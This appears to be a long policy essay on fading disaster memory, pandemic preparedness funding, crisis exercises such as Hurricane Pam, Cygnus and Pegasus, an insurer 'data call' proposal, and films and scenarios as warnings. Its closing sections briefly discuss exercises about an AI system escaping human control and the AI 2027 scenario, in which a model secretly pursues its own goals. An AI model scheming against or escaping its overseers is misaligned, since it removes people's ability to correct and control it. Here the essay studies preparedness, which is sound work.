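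Cost clearly mattered in New York, where owners gave up insurance as soon as they faced the full price. In the Czech lands, the inconvenience of living away from the river may also have mattered. A family needed water every day, while an extreme flood came once in several generations, so Fanta and colleagues accept that founders may have remembered the danger and built by the river anyway.

### A model of fading alertness

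Flood researchers often assume that alertness jumps after a disaster and then shrinks by a constant proportion each year:

*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ exp(−*kt*)

*M*₀ is the level of alertness just after the disaster, *t* is the number of years since, and *k* is the rate of loss. Alertness halves every ln(2)/*k* years. With a half-life of three years, Gallagher's 9% rise would shrink to about 1% nine years after its peak, which would be hard to detect. Studies that found shorter effects imply a faster decline.

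Disasters do not arrive on schedule. If they strike at random, once every *T* years on average, the gap before the next one follows an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are more common than long ones. The expected share of alertness left when the next disaster strikes is the average over all possible gaps:

∫₀^∞ exp(−*kt*) × (1/*T*) exp(−*t*/*T*) d*t* = 1/(1 + *kT*)

| Average gap between disasters | Share left, half-life of 3 years | Share left, half-life of 18 years |
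|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 46% | 84% |
| 30 years | 13% | 46% |
| 100 years | 4% | 21% |

These half-lives are illustrative. Even the 13% average overstates how much alertness usually remains, because a few disasters that follow quickly pull it up. With an average gap of 30 years, half of all gaps are longer than about 21 years, and by then less than 1% of the alertness is left. A society whose alertness fades this way would be fairly well prepared for frequent dangers but almost unprepared for rare ones.

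Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, simulated this kind of forgetting in a riverside town. Townspeople who forgot quickly and took big risks settled too close to the water, and floods destroyed the town. Those who never forgot and avoided all risk moved so far from the river that the economy collapsed. The second result follows from the assumption that the town's income depends on being near the river, but it suggests that permanent alarm can also do harm. Levees could make matters worse if people trusted them so much that they stopped worrying.

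### Panic and neglect in pandemic funding

Governments can keep paying for preparation after citizens lose interest, but their spending follows a pattern similar to the issue-attention cycle. Money arrives during an outbreak and runs out afterwards, which public-health experts call the cycle of panic and neglect.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States began giving state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 the grant had fallen to $675 million, worth about half as much after inflation. It took nearly 20 years to lose half its value, a much slower decline than in household insurance. Congress also approved large sums for the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika, but only after each emergency had begun. Health departments can use one-off payments to buy masks and tests, but not to offer epidemiologists long-term jobs.

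### What COVID-19 has left

COVID-19 led to new agencies, funds and international rules. The European Union and Britain each founded a health-security agency in 2021, and Japan opened a national institute for infectious diseases and health emergencies in 2025. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on cross-border outbreaks, took effect in September 2025 and created a new alert level for pandemics. The United States rejected the amendments, and it left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

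The most ambitious measure, a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, is unfinished. The WHO's member states adopted it on 20 May 2025, but countries cannot ratify it until they settle an annex. The annex would require them to share dangerous pathogens and genetic data quickly, in return for fairer access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), negotiators now aim to finish it by May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects had already warned against delay.

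The new money is small compared with the need. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that the world needed about $10 billion a year in additional international funding, so these awards would cover about 5% of one year's gap. Both organisations have an interest in a high estimate, but even a quarter of that figure would be about five times the awards.

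Abramsky (2026) reports in *Experts Sound the Alarm* that American states and localities have lost roughly $11.4 billion in funding for pandemic response since the start of 2025. The federal health department said it cancelled these grants because the pandemic was over. Much of the money was meant to be temporary, and a judge blocked some of the cuts in states that sued. But health departments had also used the money to improve their laboratories and disease tracking. In *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026), Trust for America's Health blames the public health system's weakness on long neglect as well as the latest cuts.

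Forgetting cannot explain this decline, since nearly every adult alive remembers COVID-19. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that barely three years after the pandemic ended, many world leaders have little appetite for preparing for another. People also disagree about what COVID-19 taught them. By late 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public-health officials, because many voters thought lockdowns and mask rules had done more harm than good. In 2025 the federal government cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind two of the most successful COVID-19 vaccines. A disaster can therefore weaken some of a country's defences even while everyone remembers it.

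Some people hope to protect funding for pandemic preparedness by classing it as defence. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that health officials and drug-company executives at a summit in October 2026 urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security. The executives would profit from this, but the idea has some merit, since governments keep paying for armies in peacetime. However, officials might then prepare for deliberate attacks and neglect natural outbreaks, much as American preparedness money moved from natural disasters to terrorism after 2001.

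### What outlasts the witnesses

Institutional memory is what an organisation or state still knows and does about a past event after the people who lived through it have left. A community can keep a similar memory without any formal organisation. Simeulue, an Indonesian island near the source of the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, had lost many people to a tsunami in 1907. Islanders passed the memory down in tales and songs, along with a word for the wave, *smong*, and a rule to run to the hills if the ground shook hard and the sea drew back. In 2004 about seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died, while the tsunami killed well over 100,000 on the nearby coast of Sumatra.

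That memory lasted 97 years, far longer than the Czech villagers' memory of floods, probably in part because its lesson was easier to follow. Running to the nearby hills takes an hour, while living away from a river is a burden every day. Earthquakes are also frequent on Simeulue, so each generation had occasion to retell the story. The rule would fail if the earthquake that caused a tsunami felt weak. In 1896 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan felt weak, so people had little reason to flee, and the tsunami killed about 22,000.

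Drills preserve a response by making people repeat it. Japan holds disaster drills every 1 September, the anniversary of the 1923 earthquake that killed about 105,000 people around Tokyo. Hardly anyone who takes part remembers that earthquake. The city of Kamaishi had almost 3,000 schoolchildren when a tsunami struck in 2011. Nearly all of them survived, many because they had practised running to high ground. But drills can teach the wrong response. In one district of Kamaishi, organisers had held tsunami drills at a community centre because it was easier to reach than the official refuge on higher ground. Many residents went there in 2011, and well over 100 died when the wave flooded the building.

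A standing agency employs people to watch for a danger when nobody else is worried about it. The Dutch water boards, some of which date from the 13th century, maintain dikes and raise their own taxes, so they do not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money each year. Even so, a storm in 1953 broke through dikes that engineers had warned were too low, and 1,836 people died. An agency without its own income is easier to neglect. In 2022 Congress passed a law creating a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, so that no president could simply close it, as had happened to the office set up after Ebola. By the middle of 2025 the new office still existed in law, but it had almost no staff and could do very little.

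Automatic renewal lets preparation continue until somebody decides to stop it. Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance in multi-year policies or renewing it automatically, so that homeowners who buy it after a flood stay covered. In New York, many owners lost their cover when a temporary policy ended, partly because they had to choose a new one and partly because the higher price put them off. But automatic renewal can waste money. Most American flood policies cost 30–40% more than the damage they are expected to cover, and people who buy in a panic may insure more than they need. A government that renews a programme without reviewing it may also keep paying for defences against the wrong danger.

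A statute can remain in force long after people have forgotten why legislators passed it. But officials might not enforce it, as with the American rule that owners of new buildings in flood zones must insure them if they have a federally backed loan. Some laws also expire. Parts of the main American pandemic preparedness law lapsed in September 2023 because Congress had not renewed them.

Even a statute that officials enforce can become outdated if the danger changes. California's AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. The law therefore requires a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

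## Whether crisis exercises can replace experience

Kamaishi's drills and Simeulue's songs passed on the lessons of real tsunamis. No society has lived through an AI catastrophe, so practising for one requires an invented scenario. Governments practise for other dangers this way with tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts play out their decisions in a fictional crisis. In larger exercises, agencies also use their real control rooms, staff and equipment.

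An exercise gives people practice, exposes gaps in plans, and introduces officials who would otherwise meet for the first time in an emergency. But it usually doesn't frighten the public, because nobody gets hurt, and it usually doesn't lead to an inquiry into who was to blame or to emergency funding from the legislature. These reactions helped bring about reforms after MERS and Three Mile Island.

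### Learning from events that never happened

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations can learn about events that rarely or never happen to them. It describes two ways to extend a short history. An organisation can study near-histories, which include near misses such as two airliners nearly colliding, or construct hypothetical histories by using what it knows about the system to work out what might happen.

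Suppose an airport has never had a collision but records 20 close approaches a year, and a simulation suggests that one in 400 of them would end in a collision. The expected rate is

20 × 1/400 = 0.05 collisions a year, or one every 20 years

The figure of 20 near misses a year comes from near-histories, and the 1/400 chance that each becomes a collision comes from simulated, hypothetical ones. An error in the simulation makes the estimate wrong too. If the true chance is 1/40, the airport should expect a collision every two years rather than every 20. March and colleagues cautioned that their methods do not guarantee that people will agree on what an event meant.

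The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) is a hypothetical history about AI. It examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and outlines two fictional attacks. It also makes nine predictions that later events could prove wrong, more than most scenarios do.

### Hurricane Pam

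In July 2004, 270 experts met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for an eight-day exercise about a fictional hurricane called Pam. The Sun Journal (2005) put the cost of the project at $1 million. In the scenario, the storm brought more than 20 inches of rain and flooded New Orleans, and the planners estimated that it could kill more than 60,000 people. Participants then drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care.

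Senator Susan Collins, who led a Senate investigation, said that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had repeatedly delayed the exercise and then cut its funding, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). State officials had planned to simulate an evacuation of the city and a storm that breached the levees. After the cuts, they simulated a weaker storm and left out the evacuation. FEMA also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, so officials had produced no further plans when Hurricane Katrina arrived a month later.

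Katrina killed more than 1,500 people. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) concluded that officials had information about what such a storm could do, but leaders at every level did not seem to grasp it. Michael Brown, then head of FEMA, said he was almost sure the report on the Hurricane Pam exercise had never reached the White House.

State and local officials said they had used ideas from Pam. For example, rescuers took people from rooftops to nearby high ground and went back for more, leaving others to take them to shelters. But nobody had arranged enough buses, and tens of thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome stadium and the convention centre.

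The evacuation by car went much better, and more than a million people left the region before Katrina. Hurricane Ivan had threatened New Orleans in September 2004, two months after Pam. It turned away, but the evacuation caused enormous traffic jams, and Louisiana rewrote its traffic plan afterward. One of the most successful parts of the response to Katrina therefore owed more to a real near miss than to the exercise. The traffic jams were also easier to fix than most of the problems Pam had exposed, because reversing lanes was cheap and within the state's power.

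### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day exercise on MERS that England's chief medical officer commissioned in February 2016. In the scenario, an outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before and discussed quarantining people in hotels. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

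According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the health department never assigned these actions to anyone. The department completed neither the briefing paper nor the quarantine plan. In September 2020 it acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood Asian countries' responses. South Korea, which had suffered the outbreak itself, had begun changing its laws and budget within months of it.

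In the much larger Exercise Cygnus, more than 950 people spent three days in October 2016 playing out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. They concluded that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. One concerned social care, which would have to support patients whom hospitals discharged to free beds.

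In February 2017 a committee of British ministers discussed pandemic influenza without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion. The committee asked for a board to improve readiness, and then never met again. The board was short of staff from the start. From November 2018 it did not meet for a year, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

By June 2020 the British government had completed 8 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Scotland had completed 14 by the time the pandemic struck. Northern Ireland had drawn up its own list of ten areas for improvement and completed six, according to NHS Providers' *Covid 19 public inquiry module 1 week 5*. These counts are crude because they give a revised document the same weight as an expansion of social care. They do show that Cygnus led to some work, including a draft emergency law that Parliament passed in an expanded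 form in March 2020.

Leaving the EU without a deal was also a crisis that had not happened, but it had a date, and ministers knew they would be held responsible for it. The government recruited about 15,000 extra staff and increased its stocks of critical medicines. Ministers later told the Inquiry that these preparations had helped the response to COVID-19. Officials can evidently prepare for a crisis they have not experienced when they expect it within months.

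Even if the government had implemented all 22 lessons from Cygnus, it would have been unready for much of the Covid-19 pandemic. Cygnus assumed influenza and began when the virus was already widespread, so nobody practised stopping it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, no British exercise before 2020 covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services and councils in England and Wales, took part in Cygnus. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) only suggested that organisations review its lessons and decide whether to act on them.

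### What Britain changed after COVID-19

The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said governments should publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan stating who will do what.

Britain held the three main days of its next large exercise, Pegasus, in September and October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records. The design of Pegasus corrected several faults in Cygnus.

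| | Cygnus, 2016 | Pegasus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Influenza | A new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that can cause meningitis and paralysis |
| Starting point | Seventh week of the pandemic | First appearance of the disease |
| Stages | Response to a widespread virus | Emergence, containment and mitigation, with recovery planned for 2026 |
| Public report | 2020, after the pandemic had begun | Promised for winter 2026 |

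The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in 2026, uses early findings from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 influenza plan. The magazine National Health Executive reports that the strategy includes better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment behind it at about £1 billion. However, the full report on Pegasus was due more than a year after the main exercise days.

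Pegasus seems to have influenced policy far more quickly than Cygnus did. But it took place after COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, and while a public inquiry was scrutinising the government. It shows that a government may take exercises seriously after a disaster, but it doesn't show that exercises can replace the experience of one.

### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 the American health department, HHS, ran a four-stage exercise called Crimson Contagion about a bird flu that had begun to spread between people. The main stage took place on 13–16 August, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). IEM, a company that worked on the exercise, says in *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise* that it involved 12 states and was the most extensive exercise of its kind HHS had ever held.

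HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) describes a simulated pandemic in which tourists carried a virus out of China. The scenario projected 110 million infected Americans, 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 deaths. Participants found that the government had too little money for a severe pandemic and that federal agencies did not know which of them was responsible for what. Both problems recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

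The Trump administration did little about many of these findings, according to a New York Times investigation that HuffPost summarised. But this is a harsh test of the exercise, because HHS dated its final report January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. No government could have rebuilt its stockpiles and supply chains in the five months after the main exercise.

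The fairer criticism is that officials already knew about many of the gaps. The shortage of masks dated from 2009. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, found that federal agencies did not routinely work together to look for patterns in the results of exercises and real emergencies. An agency could therefore record the same problem several times without anyone asking why it kept coming back.

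The office that ran the Crimson Contagion exercise received some of the $5.4 billion in emergency money that Congress approved during the Ebola epidemic, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*.

### Whether exercises improve performance

These famous cases are a biased sample because journalists and investigators look for ignored exercises when a disaster response goes badly, but rarely look for useful ones when it goes well.

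South Korea ran an exercise that worked. On 17 December 2019, its disease control agency held a tabletop exercise about a family who returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. The participants worked out how to test for an unidentified coronavirus, and used the method when COVID-19 arrived weeks later. The choice of scenario was lucky, but they also had the laboratories, legal powers and budget that the country had put in place after MERS. In Britain, participants in Exercise Alice had many of the same ideas but few of these resources.

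Broader reviews have found limited evidence on how well exercises work. In 2004 Edbert Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of disaster training for hospital staff. Drills seemed to help staff learn procedures, but the studies were too weak to support firm conclusions. A 2017 review of health-emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that most research relied on participants' own reports of their knowledge and confidence, and people may feel better prepared after an exercise even if they aren't.

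The evidence is stronger for debriefings, in which participants discuss their performance afterwards. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in 2013 and found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. Many of those samples involved small teams that soon repeated a similar task. A government may not face another pandemic for ten years, and by then most of the people at the debriefing will have changed jobs.

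The response to the Manchester Arena bombing shows why confidence is a poor measure of preparedness. After a suicide bomber killed 22 people there in May 2017, many health workers who treated the victims said that earlier exercises had helped them. But the public inquiry found that the police officer in charge of the initial response was overwhelmed, a problem that had appeared in an exercise the year before. Firefighters took more than two hours to reach the scene.

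Researchers could learn more if organisations reviewed their exercises in the same way. According to a National Academies paper, the United States has no standard method for reviewing exercises and emergencies, and fear of legal liability discourages frank reviews. Comparisons between places are also unreliable, because a well-run city probably holds more exercises and would respond better to an emergency even without them.

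### Plans as reassurance

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some disaster plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for events that nobody knows how to control, and their main effect is to persuade the public, and often the organisation itself, that somebody is in charge. One of Clarke's cases is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound, which assumed that crews could recover much of the oil. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the main response barge was out of service, equipment arrived many hours late, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

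An exercise can falsely reassure people, much as a harmless near miss can. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary from 2018, had heard about the Cygnus exercise, whose participants had concluded that the country was unprepared, and about the board that was supposed to act on it. "I found that reassuring," he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". In fact the board had too few staff and was about to stop meeting for a year.

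Defenders of exercises can reply that practice is useful even when the plan is wrong. On 11 September 2001, New York City lost its emergency operations centre in the attack on the World Trade Center. Officials moved to a pier on the Hudson River, where they had been setting up a bioterrorism exercise for the next day. They had no plan for losing the centre, but the pier had a large equipped space and they knew the people they needed. A realistic exercise can also expose an unworkable plan, because participants watch it fail.

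The reply is convincing for people who take part, but Clarke's objection still applies to the leaders and voters who hear only that an exercise took place. Publishing the failures, as the Inquiry recommended, would make it harder to mistake an exercise for preparedness. The objection is especially relevant to AI, since nobody has experience of regaining control of an AI system that is resisting.

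### Exercises about AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams act as governments and AI companies, choosing policies and research projects over several simulated years and negotiating with each other. Facilitators decide the outcomes, partly by rolling dice. Players have included officials, researchers and people from the technology industry. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what they had learned from 43 games over four years. Teams often fell into destabilising races, and avoiding catastrophe usually required rivals to cooperate.

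The game cannot show how likely such races are, because its designers wrote the rules, facilitators judged the results, and no comparison group played under different assumptions. Players may still learn from it how quickly a reasonable fear of falling behind can lead to reckless decisions. No known law or government programme resulted from it. The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing its scenario "AI 2027".

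*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) quotes the research organisation RAND's conclusion that governments "lack a common framework" for analysing and responding to an AI system that escapes human control. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players acted as the American president's senior security advisers during a deadly cyberattack. Their choices depended heavily on whether they believed that a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system acting alone was responsible. This is a useful warning, because finding out who or what was responsible might take days in a real attack.

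Two American government exercises did lead to a voluntary playbook on how companies and agencies can share information about attacks on AI systems. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought officials and AI companies together in June and September 2024 to practise responding to such attacks. It published the playbook, based partly on these exercises, in January 2025. The playbook covers ordinary security incidents, which were already CISA's responsibility, but not loss of control. As with Louisiana's traffic plan, the agency made an inexpensive fix that was within its power.

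### Asking insurers to price an invented AI disaster

In August 2026, Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard University, and two co-authors proposed an annual exercise in which the American government would describe an imaginary AI disaster and require insurers to estimate what it would cost. The Treasury already does this for terrorism.

The terrorism programme dates from 2002, after the attacks of 11 September had made insurers reluctant to cover further ones. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the largest losses. Once an attack is big enough to activate the programme, each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the losses above that. For an insurer with $500 million in premiums and $400 million in losses, the calculation is

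deductible = 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million

government's share = 0.8 × ($400 million − $100 million) = $240 million

The insurer would pay the remaining $160 million. The government must recover much of its spending through surcharges on premiums, unless total losses are extremely large.

The annual exercise, known as a data call, began in 2016. Treasury officials write and publish a detailed scenario. Each insurer checks which of its customers would suffer losses, estimates the total, and works out how much it and the government would each pay. A separate company combines the answers so that the Treasury sees anonymous totals. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

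In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact coordinates of the crash and an assumption about how soon the cloud service returns. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4–7 million a year.

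Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would give policymakers figures that ordinary war games do not produce, and would train insurers to think about events with no precedent. Insurers now lack reliable data on AI incidents, according to Econofact, an economics website. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

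The proposal has an advantage over most exercises because the law would require it every year, regardless of a minister's interest. It could also strengthen the case for funding preparedness, since a treasury that has seen an estimate of $100 billion for a power-grid attack may find it easier to justify spending $100 million on defences.

But the data call estimates only how much a disaster would cost if it happened. The expected yearly loss is

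Σ *p*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the yearly probability of disaster *i* and *L*ᵢ is its cost. Insurers would supply *L*ᵢ, while *p*ᵢ would remain a guess. With a loss of $240 billion, a probability of one in 1,000 gives an expected loss of $240 million a year, and a probability of one in 100 gives $2.4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. The data call as they describe it would not do that, because insurers have to price whatever scenario the Treasury chooses.

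They also cite evidence that the terrorism insurance market has grown stronger since 2002. The government's promise to share losses probably explains much of that improvement, since the market was recovering before the data calls began.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and could set off further disasters, so a scenario about a few buildings may be a poor model. They answer that even a new cause would often produce familiar damage, such as power cuts, illness and lost business, which insurers know how to price. That is reasonable for a cyberattack or a pandemic, but not for a permanent loss of human control, because insurers and courts might no longer be able to settle claims.

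## Whether films, scenarios and forecasts can replace experience

An exercise usually reaches a few hundred officials, while a film or a published scenario can reach millions of people, and sometimes a president. If a story could alarm people as much as a near miss does, societies could be warned without first being put in danger. Psychologists have tested a simpler version of this idea by comparing people who read about a risk with people who learn about it from experience.

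### Reading about a risk and living with it

In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 Israeli students a series of gambles for small sums. In one, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble lost slightly more on average (0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points), so the certain loss resembled a cheap insurance premium.

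Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unmarked buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random. They could press as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for real money. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds and 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Over six gambles, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students who read the odds chose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it really was, while those who learned from experience chose as if it were less likely.

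Many of the button-pressers had simply not seen the rare outcome often enough. They typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of missing a 10% outcome seven times in a row is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

All 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Students also gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently.

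Some critics think small samples explain the whole gap, since a student who never saw the loss had no reason to fear it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than small samples can explain. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues also found a gap, but a much smaller one on average. The dispute matters less for disasters, because everyone's sample is small. If a flood has a 1% chance each year, someone who remembers 30 years has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of never having seen one.

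People can only learn about an AI catastrophe from descriptions, so the experiment seems to imply that they will worry about it more than the odds justify. But Hertwig and colleagues gave the participants who read descriptions an exact probability, while AI experts disagree so widely that people can choose an estimate that doesn't worry them.

Later experiments gave participants both a description of a risk and experience of its results. They knew that they could lose 1 for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first most preferred the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, most preferred the gamble. People likewise weigh warnings about AI against their many experiences of using it, nearly all of them harmless.

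### Simulated floods and crashes

A simulation might narrow the gap by giving people something closer to experience. In a 2013 paper, Ruud Zaalberg and Cees Midden reported that Dutch participants who were shown a flood in an interactive three-dimensional simulation were more motivated to evacuate and to buy flood insurance than those who saw less immersive presentations. In 2022, Jantsje Mol and colleagues reported that people who had gone through a flood in virtual reality spent more on protecting a house in an investment game than people who had not.

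Simulation can also help people remember what to do. Luca Chittaro and Fabio Buttussi taught aircraft safety with either an immersive game about an emergency or an ordinary safety card. A week later, the players still knew what they had learned, while those who had read the card had forgotten some of it.

These results are promising, but they concern intentions, games and knowledge over a short period, and don't show that anyone protected a real house. The Dutch participants already knew that floods happen, so the simulation only had to make a flood feel close. Someone who doubts that an AI system could escape human control may be just as doubtful after watching a simulation of it.

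### Films that presidents and ministers watched

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, drew about 100 million viewers on 20 November 1983. President Reagan had watched it at Camp David six weeks earlier. In his diary he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure a nuclear war never happened.

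According to a popular story, the film led to the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying so. Meyer has called the telegram a myth. Reagan had proposed getting rid of these missiles in November 1981, two years before the film. Three days after the broadcast, the first of the new American missiles began arriving in West Germany, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

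Reagan also had real reasons for alarm that autumn. Military leaders briefed him on the plans for nuclear war, and intelligence later suggested that some Soviet officials had feared a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. In a memoir, Reagan compared the briefing with the film. The film probably strengthened his existing fear of nuclear war, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the briefing and the intelligence.

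The film changed the public's views even less. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University interviewed Americans before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their opinions on nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film made nuclear war more prominent in viewers' minds but did little to change their views on what to do about it. Most Americans already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible. They disagreed about whether more weapons or fewer would prevent one, which the film did not settle.

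The evidence that *WarGames* changed policy is stronger. In this 1983 thriller, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it on 4 June, the day after its release. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan recounted the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey reported back a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, after a long official review, Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers.

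The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had warned in 1967 that computers on a network would be hard to secure. His warning had been available for 16 years before the film led a president to ask about the danger.

Congress also had a real incident to consider. In the summer of 1983, the public learned that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Members of a House committee watched a clip from *WarGames* at a hearing that September, and Congress passed its first law against computer hacking the next year. The directive gave the National Security Agency, a military spy agency, a large role in protecting civilian computers, but in 1987 Congress handed much of that role to a civilian agency.

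*The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel about a terrorist attack on New York with an engineered virus, had a similar effect on President Clinton. He asked officials whether such an attack was plausible and met a group of scientists in April 1998. Congress then paid for a national stockpile of drugs and vaccines, which ran short of masks after 2009. Here too there was another cause, since a cult had killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

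The British example is weaker. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said on the radio in February 2021 that the film *Contagion* (2011) had influenced the country's approach to buying COVID-19 vaccines. In the film, people argue most fiercely once a vaccine exists and they have to compete for it. Hancock added that the film was not the main source of advice. Britain had ordered more than 350 million doses of seven vaccines by the end of 2020, but a taskforce of scientists and industry experts had also advised it to order several different ones. *Contagion* may have improved a decision during the pandemic, but it did not prompt Britain to prepare in the more than eight years between the film's release and the outbreak.

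*WarGames* and *The Cobra Event* each prompted a president to ask a question, and experts then supplied evidence that the danger was real. Both presidents could also act largely through existing agencies. But, as with disasters and exercises, the alarming films that leaders watched and forgot are missing from the record.

### AI 2027 and its readers

Films about murderous machines have been popular for decades without producing much AI policy. In June 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about competition with China, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and called the nightmare scenario "a wake-up call for Congress" (transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He said that no AI should be released until it was known to be safe. He was already working on a bill to require this of human-level AI, so the clip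 illustrated his proposal rather than inspiring it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential written scenario about AI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors meant it as a forecast and say their goal was "predictive accuracy", not to recommend anything. It tells a detailed story in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up AI research while racing a Chinese rival, and one of its models secretly pursues its own goals. In one ending, the race continues and humanity dies out. In the other, the Americans slow down enough to keep control, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

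Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's post on reactions to *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about its sequel, put the eventual readership in the millions. The best-documented reader in government is Vice President JD Vance. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper, on the same podcast where Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo earlier that month (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025).

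Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered "I don't know" and worried that China would not also pause. The blog post *se gyges response to ai 2027* treats this as proof that the AI 2027 scenario failed. It argues that people read the story as a warning about losing to China because the race drives most of the plot. A reader replied that American officials view every new technology as a contest with China, so a vice president discussing a pause at all was a success.

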